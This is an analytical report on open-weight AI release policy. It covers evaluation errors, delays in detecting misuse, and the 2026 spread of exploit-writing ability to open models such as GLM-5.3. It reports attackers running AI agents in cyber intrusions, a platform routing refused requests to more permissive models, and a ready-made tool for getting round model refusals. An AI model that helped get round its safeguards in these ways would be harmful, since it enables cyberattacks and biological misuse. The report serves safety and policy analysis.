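Kaplan supports sharing such data, but reinforcement learning can produce large gains that don't show up in loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's comparison. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127, while o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of that 22-point gain to reinforcement learning.

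Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, well below o3's, but scored 12 points lower on the index. That difference in loss equals more than a year of progress at the rate Cotra and Denain found for the years before 2026.

Developers can also change the measured loss by changing how they set up the training or the test. A limit on loss alone might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Loss is therefore useful for spotting a stronger base model, but slow improvement in loss is no evidence that the next release will be a small step.

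### How many months of warning do these errors cost?

The table converts the errors into time. The sampling-noise figures are based on the assumptions that models gain 14 ECI points a year and that the cyber tasks separate models about as sharply as ARC-AGI (for the lower figures) or WeirdML (for the higher ones). For METR's software tasks, the conversion uses a doubling time of four months. The pass-or-fail row is based on the assumption that testers would have raised the alarm once models averaged five steps on The Last Ones. If progress was steady, models reached that point around March 2025, a year before the first full attack.

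| Source of error | Example | Warning lost |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 70 tasks | Scores must differ by 17 points | 3–7 months |
| Noise, 8 expert tasks | Scores must differ by 49 points | 8–21 months |
| Pass-or-fail scoring | Alarm at the first full attack, not at five steps | about 12 months |
| Small token budget | 3.1 hours measured instead of 10.5 | 10 months |
| Nearly saturated test | 12 hours estimated when the truth could be 66 | up to 10 months |
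| Wrong human task times | Task length too low by a factor of 2.3 | 5 months |
| Reliance on pretraining loss | Gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet missed | 8 months |

These figures are rough, and they can't simply be added together because two of the errors overlap. A larger token budget may also turn partial attacks into full ones, which a pass-or-fail score would count. Noise and wrong estimates of how long tasks take humans can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, whereas a small budget or a pass-or-fail score nearly always delays the warning.

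Any one of these errors can outweigh the benefit of frequent releases. If the detection delay in the worked example is ten months instead of 1.7, the time needed between the first visible misuse and an unacceptable release rises from 9.7 months to 18 months, or 21 ECI points, even with a release every two months. Monthly releases would shorten this by only one month, while a test with a realistic budget could eliminate most of the ten-month detection delay.

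A ten-month error would also eliminate the early warning from closed models, which are only four to seven months ahead of open ones in cyber capability. If testers gave a closed model too small a budget, they could judge it safe and not detect the danger until an equally capable open model had been available for three to six months.

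## How long does it take to learn that a released model is dangerous?

In the worked example, evidence about a new model takes three months (L in the inequality) to arrive. The real delay depends on the kind of evidence. An automated test can give a result within days, but a laboratory trial with volunteers takes most of a year. Misuse may take even longer to discover, and some may never be discovered.

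Automated tests are fast because a computer runs the tasks and marks the answers, so most of the delay comes from waiting for access to the model, checking the results and publishing them. AISI published its comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models within about six weeks of the release. Other results take longer to appear. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported the security firm Irregular's results on 29 October. So three months is a reasonable allowance for automated cyber tests.

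### Trials with novices

An automated biology test can't show whether a beginner could follow a model's instructions at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of this question. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that mimic making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Among those with access to models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

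The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and used models available when it began, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the trial ended and 237 days, or nearly eight months, after it began. Designing the trial, getting ethical approval and recruiting volunteers took additional time.

In those 237 days, developers published 11 of the open-weight models in the release table above, from Kimi K2 to Qwen 3.5. Five set records, and the best open-weight ECI score rose from 142.0 to 148.2. Kimi K2.5, released three weeks before the results came out, passed o3's score of 147.1. Participants also had access to GPT-5 (150.0) for the last two weeks of the trial, and GLM-5.1 passed that score seven weeks after the results came out. General scores are only a rough guide to biological skill, but if the trial had found o3 dangerous,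 the warning would probably have come too late to stop the release of a comparable open model.

If L is 7.8 months instead of three, the time needed between the first visible danger and an unacceptable release in the two-monthly example rises from 9.7 months to 14.5 months, or about 17 ECI points.

Even after eight months, the answer was imprecise. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials, which would improve the evidence but delay it.

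Counting partial progress helped here, as it does with simulated cyberattacks. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. The models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further into them, though they didn't clearly help people finish.

Studies without laboratory work are easier to run but can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* used conversations with three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. It found that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from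 synthetic DNA, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

These findings may be consistent with the laboratory trial, because a model can give correct instructions that a beginner fails to carry out. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A government that acted on computer-based studies would get earlier warnings but more false alarms. If it waited for laboratory results, it would learn mostly about models that newer ones had already surpassed.

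### Attacks that used open-weight models

Learning from misuse involves several delays. Someone has to start using the model for harm, an investigator has to find out, and the finding has to reach the people who decide on the next release. Only one well-documented case gives dates for nearly all of these steps.

DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. In June the security company Hunt.io found a server where hackers had left their files open to anyone (*Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek*, 2026). The hackers were running Anthropic's agent program Claude Code with V4-Pro as the underlying model. They had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked two Taiwanese companies. The recovered logs of the AI sessions start on 8 June, 45 days after the release, and Hunt.io ran the search that led to the server on 10 June. It notified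 the victims and national cybersecurity teams on 6 July and waited seven days to publish, so the public learned of the case about 80 days after the release.

Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, found another attacker who had connected DeepSeek to an agent program and controlled it through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent chose software to attack, downloaded public exploit code and looked for vulnerable servers, but it didn't break into any. The attacker did steal data from three organisations, but by conventional means. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, is dated 30 July, 12 weeks after the session. Unit 42 does not name the DeepSeek version, so the time from release to use is unknown.

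Other cases have even fewer dates. A Chinese law enforcement agency uploaded status reports on its influence operations to ChatGPT. According to CyberScoop, the reports mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek, that the agency ran locally. OpenAI made the case public on 25 February 2026. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers linked to the Chinese government used DeepSeek throughout their operations. TeamT5 estimates that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV. Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* dates the original story to 24 August.

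| Model | First known use | Public | How investigators learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 June 2026 | About 13 July 2026 | Hackers left their files open |
| DeepSeek, version unknown | 7 May 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | The attacker's AI agent exposed its own files |
| DeepSeek, run locally | Unknown | 25 February 2026 | The user also uploaded reports to ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek and other open models | Unknown | 24 August 2026 | TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs |

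In the first three cases, investigators depended on a mistake by the attacker. In the second case, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed its owner's target lists, session logs and passwords for AI services. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed.

There is no comparable case with dates for fraud. Anthropic uncovered a scam that used a network of fake dating apps. Claude played most of the characters, while a small model from another provider suggested replies for paid human workers. Anthropic did not name the small model, so outsiders can't tell whether it was open-weight.

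The V4-Pro case fits the three-month assumption for L, but it's only one case, and the quickest discoveries are the first to become known. Suppose a large number of attacks began six months ago, and each has the same chance of discovery every month, with an average delay of 24 months. Investigators would have found only 22% of them by now. The delay for those would average 2.9 months, so anyone looking only at known cases would think detection took about three months on average, when the true average is two years.

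### Why misuse of open weights comes to light late

Misuse of a released model is hard to detect mainly because a model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no record with its developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a surveillance system built for Mali's intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The builder used Claude to write the software, but the system ran on local models. Anthropic could ban the builder's account, but that did not affect the finished system. Anthropic knew about the system only because the builder had used Claude.

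Many people who misuse open-weight models don't run the weights themselves. The attacker in Unit 42's case used DeepSeek's own online service, so DeepSeek could have kept logs and closed the account. Hunt.io's account does not establish how the hackers reached V4-Pro. The evidence on downloaded weights is therefore even more limited. The agency in OpenAI's case is the only user in the table known to have run the model locally, and its date of first use is missing.

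Even when investigators know that an attacker used AI, they may not know which model. TeamT5 said it couldn't always tell, and identified one group's model only as likely DeepSeek. Attackers also mix models. The attacker Unit 42 described had set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax alongside DeepSeek, and had apparently used OpenAI's Codex on folders of exploit code, but no chat logs survived. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes another operator's server, which held files from both Claude and Qwen and settings for DeepSeek.

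Attackers also need time to adapt a new model, though sometimes not much. Unit 42's attacker had a ready-made tool for getting round a model's refusals, so fine-tuning wasn't necessary. The cost of running a model may delay misuse for longer. In August, about four weeks after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving it and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. If TeamT5 was right, misuse could start once computing gets cheaper, and by then Moonshot may have released a successor.

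Publication adds delay for both open and closed models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered misuse from the last quarter of 2025 and came out on 12 February, when the events were between six weeks and four and a half months old. Anthropic's September report covered events as far back as December 2025. Investigators can shorten the delay by privately telling governments and other developers, as Hunt.io and Anthropic did, but the public and any open-weight developers who weren't told still have to wait for publication.

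### What a hosted service can see

A company that runs a model for its customers can detect misuse as it happens. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen requests as they arrive, monitors usage afterward, and has a team that investigates suspicious accounts. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. It banned the associated accounts the same month but did not allege that the scientists meant harm.

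The company can also search its records afterwards. Anthropic looked through 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In another analysis, it found that in under a year, medium- and high-risk users had grown from 33% to 56% of those it caught misusing Claude for cyber operations. The company can also tell which of its models people misused. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, and that was a case of copying a model's abilities. A release-by-release policy needs this information to connect a rise in misuse with a particular release.

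Hosted services still miss a lot of misuse. The chikungunya platform's operator was back within days of the ban, and the platform hid the scientists' requests by using a service that stored no data. A group of criminals used one stolen access key for about three weeks. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that Chinese state hackers got Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025 before Anthropic stopped them, and that the public learned of it only in mid-November.

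However, the provider of a hosted model can act on misuse before publishing anything about it. OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believed belonged to Unit 42's attacker before Unit 42 contacted it. In June 2025 Google found experimental malware that prompted Gemini to rewrite its code to avoid detection, and disabled the associated assets while the malware was still in testing. Security researchers can recover some of the same evidence from attackers' computers. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompts that Cisco's security team Talos had collected this way. But this evidence covers only attackers whose computers someone has managed to examine.

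### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Cyberattacks produce many small incidents. The attacker Unit 42 described tried to break into more than 460 targets, and the hackers in the V4-Pro case scanned more than 5,890 government computers. Attackers lose little when an attempt fails, and failed attempts can leave traces on the victims' systems, so investigators have many chances to notice that attackers are getting better.

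A biological attack takes much longer to prepare, and few people try. A failed attempt may end in a private laboratory with no victims. If the attempt succeeds, people may not recognise it as an attack. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* starts its list of attacks by rogue actors in 1984, when a cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella, a common cause of ordinary food poisoning.

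A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If there are N attempts and investigators discover each with probability q, the chance that they discover at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If people used a released model for 1,000 cyberattacks and investigators had a 1% chance of discovering each one, they would almost certainly discover some. If people used it in three attempts to make a biological weapon, investigators with the same 1% chance would discover none 97% of the time. Even with a 10% chance per attempt, they would discover none 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate why the absence of known biological incidents is almost no evidence that an open-weight model is safe.

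No one has publicly traced a biological attack to an open-weight model, so there is no measured delay from release to discovery. The best available evidence of what people attempt comes from closed models. In one of Anthropic's five biological cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, the researcher had to use its weakest ones. The chikungunya platform got around similar blocks by sending more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

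## How much warning did the spread of exploit-writing models give in 2026?

Between April and September 2026, the ability to write working exploits spread from one closed model to a model that anyone can download. Nearly every step has a date, and independent testers examined most of the models, so we can work out how much warning different people had.

### April: Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

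On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It kept the model off general sale and gave selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic made this decision mainly out of concern that the model could turn a flaw into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack.

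The announcement made the skill's existence public. Fasano and colleagues later recalled that Anthropic had expected the skill to spread to other models eventually. Three weeks after the announcement, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would soon exploit more flaws that were publicly known but unpatched.

Nobody knew how long an open-weight equivalent would take. AISI's internal tests had put the open models of 2025 six to ten months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The same lag, counted from April, would put an equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027. But there was already a sign that the gap was closing. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.1 on the same day that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 24 April, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cited GLM-5.1's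 cyber skills as evidence against the common belief that models trained on a stronger model's output are always worse than that model.

### June and July: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June without reporting any cyber results, so outsiders had to measure the model's cyber abilities themselves. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' fears that AI hacking was becoming much cheaper and easier to get. It also compared the model's skill as an agent to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

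That comparison overstated GLM-5.2's cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model at about the level of the older Claude Opus 4.6. One of CAISI's main tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

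CAISI finished this work on 8 July, 22 days after the release, but the published report cites a stock market value from 17 July, so the public can't have seen it before then. AISI published its own estimate that day, putting open models four to seven months behind. It cautioned that this result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps, and noted that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

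Testers were faster with Kimi K3, because Moonshot offered it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The service opened on 16 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* seven days later, four days before the weights were due. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

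On ExploitBench, though, Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, running arbitrary code. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. So in late July, open models' average score on the benchmark was rising, but their count of complete exploits was still zero. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

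### August: GLM-5.3 and the two-week hold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these results for the two models:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Exploits completed, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |
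| ExploitGym, six hours | Exploits completed, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |

The improvement was much larger in writing exploits than in finding flaws, even allowing for the fact that CyberGym left less room for improvement. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success rose 3.7-fold on ExploitBench and 1.6-fold on CyberGym. Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed the size of the improvement on 30 October, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

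Z.ai wrote in the model card that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. It had been trying to improve at least part of this capability. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. Z.ai misjudged how large the improvement would be even though it could test GLM-5.3 throughout development. Outsiders had only GLM-5.2 to go on, so they were in a worse position to predict it.

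GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from post-training. Much of what was needed to build GLM-5.3 was therefore already public in June. Another developer with enough computing power and similar training methods could perhaps have made a comparable model from the GLM-5.2 weights. The official tests of GLM-5.2 couldn't show this, because CAISI tested it without further training and AISI made no special effort to improve its performance.

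Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 without releasing the weights, which it said it would publish two weeks later, after safety testing and hardening. In the meantime it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

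Z.ai said it had added filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections would be harder to enforce once people could download and alter the model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time without advanced techniques.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this restriction as permanent and Z.ai's as temporary. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, as planned.

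### How close did GLM-5.3 come to Mythos Preview?

CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That places it above Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but doesn't show how close it came to Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In the most direct comparison, from Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, but Mythos Preview's true success rate could still be as much as about six points higher.

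In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 had reached a level that closed models reached six to seven months earlier, which sounds less alarming than Anthropic's judgement. How far the two conflict depends on whether those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release or from October. Counting from the release gives late January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Counting from October gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A difference in subject matter can't fully explain the disagreement, since most of the tests in Epoch AI's Cyber ECI also involve writing exploits.

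ExploitBench offers another check, because three sets of testers have used it:

| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 54.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – | – |

Z.ai's scores are two to three points higher than CAISI's for the two models that both tested. If the same is true of GLM-5.3, it would score about 52% on CAISI's version, five points below Mythos Preview and 14 above Opus 4.8. This adjustment is rough, but it suggests that GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

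GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. It completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but was behind the leading closed ones, AsiaOne reported. Z.ai acknowledged that the model was better at finding and verifying flaws than at deep exploitation or complete operations, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but had posted nothing about GLM-5.3 on its blog as of 25 November.

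The results suggest that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known flaws, but may have been further behind at carrying out a whole attack. Closed models had also improved by August. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's comparison, so a model that matched April's best was still far behind.

### The warning time

Suppose GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model above level B, the level at which publishing the weights becomes unacceptable. The warning time then depends on which sign people acted on.

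| Sign | Date | Time until GLM-5.3's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 143 days |
| Axios reports researchers' concern about GLM-5.2 | 25 June | 64 days |
| AISI publishes its estimate of the lag | 17 July | 42 days |
| UK AISI and CAISI assess Kimi K3 | 23 July | 36 days |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 14 days |
| CAISI assesses GLM-5.3 | 17 September | 20 days too late |
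| Anthropic publishes its analysis | 29 September | 32 days too late |

Anyone who treated Mythos Preview as the warning had 143 days, or 4.7 months. The operators in the earlier example, who need five months to patch their industrial controllers, would have finished about nine days late even if they had started on 7 April. People who waited for official evidence about open models had at most six weeks.

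People relying on open models got little warning in 2026 because the last step in cyber skills was so large, not because testing was slow. The worked example assumes that new open-weight records come every two months and that evidence takes three months to arrive. In 2026, the next open model with better cyber skills came out after about 41 days, and the one after that about 32 days later. Official results took about a month for GLM-5.2 and a week for Kimi K3, so D and L were both shorter than the example assumes.

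GLM-5.3's large step on ExploitBench came almost three months earlier than the previous rate of progress implied. The best open-weight score rose from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 32.2% with Kimi K3 in about 41 days. At that rate, open models would have taken another 117 days to reach GLM-5.3's 54.4%, but its weights came out after 32 days. Two data points from different companies are a poor basis for a trend, but people watching only open models had little else to go on.

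The lag behind closed models gave a better forecast. Adding AISI's four to seven months to the date of Mythos Preview gives a range from early August to early November, and GLM-5.3 came out near the start of it. AISI had good reason to caution against this inference, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's data, and open models might have needed longer than usual to match it. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, they did not need longer. A defender who relied on the older lag of six to ten months would have expected the danger at least 40 days later than it came.

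B might also have been lower. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most cybercrime, so a model could change it without being the best at writing exploits. An agent that criminals can run privately could help at many stages of an attack, and one person could manage a team of such agents. On this view, the dangerous release came on 16 June, Mythos Preview gave 70 days of warning, and every official assessment of an open model in the table came too late.

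But if B requires a model that can reliably attack well-defended networks, there is no good evidence that GLM-5.3 crossed it, and the warning period would not have ended yet. People disagreed about B even during a well-documented case, so it is hard to see how they could have agreed beforehand on when to stop.

### Who could act, and what they did

Only Z.ai could stop the release of GLM-5.3. CAISI and AISI could test models and publish the results, but had no authority over a company in Beijing. Z.ai held the release for 14 days, but CAISI's assessment appeared 34 days after the announcement. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week, so two weeks can be enough for a preliminary outside check if testers get access immediately.

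Other responses took longer, coming more than six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that in October China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Defenders in Project Glasswing had the most time. According to Fasano and colleagues, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it. Confirmation alone can take a lot of work. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that in the original CyberGym research, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

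Z.ai had a similar backlog. By the time it announced GLM-5.3, the company and Chinese security teams had used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, news.baeke.info (2026) reports. They had made 53 public and were keeping the other 2,383 secret. Secrecy normally gives a project time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but two weeks after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to search the same code.

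Patches can also help attackers. ExploitBench gives a model the fix along with the vulnerable program, and attackers can do the same with any published patch. A flaw that a Glasswing partner found and a developer fixed in June was therefore still a danger in September to anyone who hadn't installed the update. Chmura predicted this problem, and models that write exploits quickly leave users less time to install updates.

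The months of warning were also unevenly shared. Glasswing partners could work with Mythos Preview for up to 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A small security team outside the programme had no access to that model, and could download a comparable one only on the day attackers could. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used this disparity to argue against restricted access, saying that open-source developers and smaller teams should have advanced defensive tools too. The argument has some force, since those teams maintain software that many others depend on. But publishing the weights gave them no head start over attackers, and OpenVuln gave them at most two weeks.

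### Attacks since the releases

By 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Nathan Lambert of Interconnects AI, whom Blanco cites. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. None of the documented attacks described earlier involved confirmed use of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

However, 6 October was only 39 days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In the best-documented earlier case, hackers' first recorded use of DeepSeek-V4-Pro came 45 days after its release, and the public learned of it after about 80 days. Even if attacks with GLM-5.3 had started on the first day, only about a third would have been known by 6 October, assuming that attacks took an average of three months to discover and had the same chance of discovery every day.

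If GLM-5.3 had followed the V4-Pro timetable, the first public report of an attack using it would have appeared around 16 November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next major open-weight release, on 4 November, so any lesson from that attack would have come too late to inform the release.

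## Do frequent small releases provide real observation points or false reassurance?

Open-weight models have been setting records about every two months, usually by a small margin. This seems to suit a release-by-release policy, since each model adds only a little new danger and people can watch it in use before the next one arrives. But how reassuring frequent releases should be depends on what people learn between them.

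### The case for small steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why a developer might prefer many small releases. OpenAI says it once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers can only practise for the leap by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, which it calls iterative deployment. Public use shows the developer how people misuse a model, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI had earlier argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition also gives institutions time to put regulation in place while the stakes are fairly low.

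The cyber releases of 2026 offer some support for this. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 showed partial hacking skill before GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits. By October people were worried enough that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If open models had gone directly from GLM-5.1 to something stronger than GLM-5.3, Moonshot would have had less evidence for that decision.

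Another argument is that withholding a model makes the next public step larger. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, points out that a company can use an unreleased model internally to build a stronger one. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, and four months later the public still couldn't. The longer a company does this, the further its models get ahead of what outsiders have seen. Society then has less time to react to each advance, a few companies hold more power, and outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. In the worked example, an open-weight developer that published only every third model would take steps of 7 points instead of 2.3.

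OpenAI and the essay mostly discuss hosted models. A hosted release closes the gap between internal and public models just as well as publishing the weights does, so closing that gap doesn't by itself justify an open-weight release. The essay also concedes that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. It describes the effect of delay over the following one to five years as uncertain, and the long-run effect as probably harmful. It cites as partial reassurance that models can refuse dangerous biology requests without hampering defenders much, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

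According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI's position favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard is especially risky for open weights, because the most convincing evidence of danger is misuse, which happens after the weights are published.

### When does a smaller step help?

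Splitting a large jump in capability into smaller releases does little good while every model is far below the danger level, because the large jump would have been harmless too. It helps most near the level where a modest improvement could enable a catastrophe. It also helps more when other safeguards are weak, since a developer with thorough tests, a wide safety margin and close monitoring of its users has less to learn from a gradual release. Open-weight developers have more to learn because they can't monitor people who run the weights themselves, but this also means they see less of what happens after each release.

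Mistakes also do more harm near the danger level. Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) estimates the harm from open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million, and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so the full estimate requires an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He describes his estimate as very uncertain, partly because nobody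 knows how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

Even so, Greenblatt argues that people who worry mainly about losing control of AI shouldn't campaign against such releases, though he wouldn't campaign for them either. Open weights let outside researchers do safety work that closed models make difficult, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely could accept all his other numbers and still oppose the releases. He notes that the benefit would shrink if closed developers gave researchers better access.

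Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful overall at higher levels of capability, such as when models make algorithmic progress in AI about 1.5 times as fast, can copy themselves and keep running without human help, or significantly speed up research on biological weapons. If Davidson is right that AI has already doubled the speed of research, closed models may have passed the first of these levels, and open models have usually followed within months.

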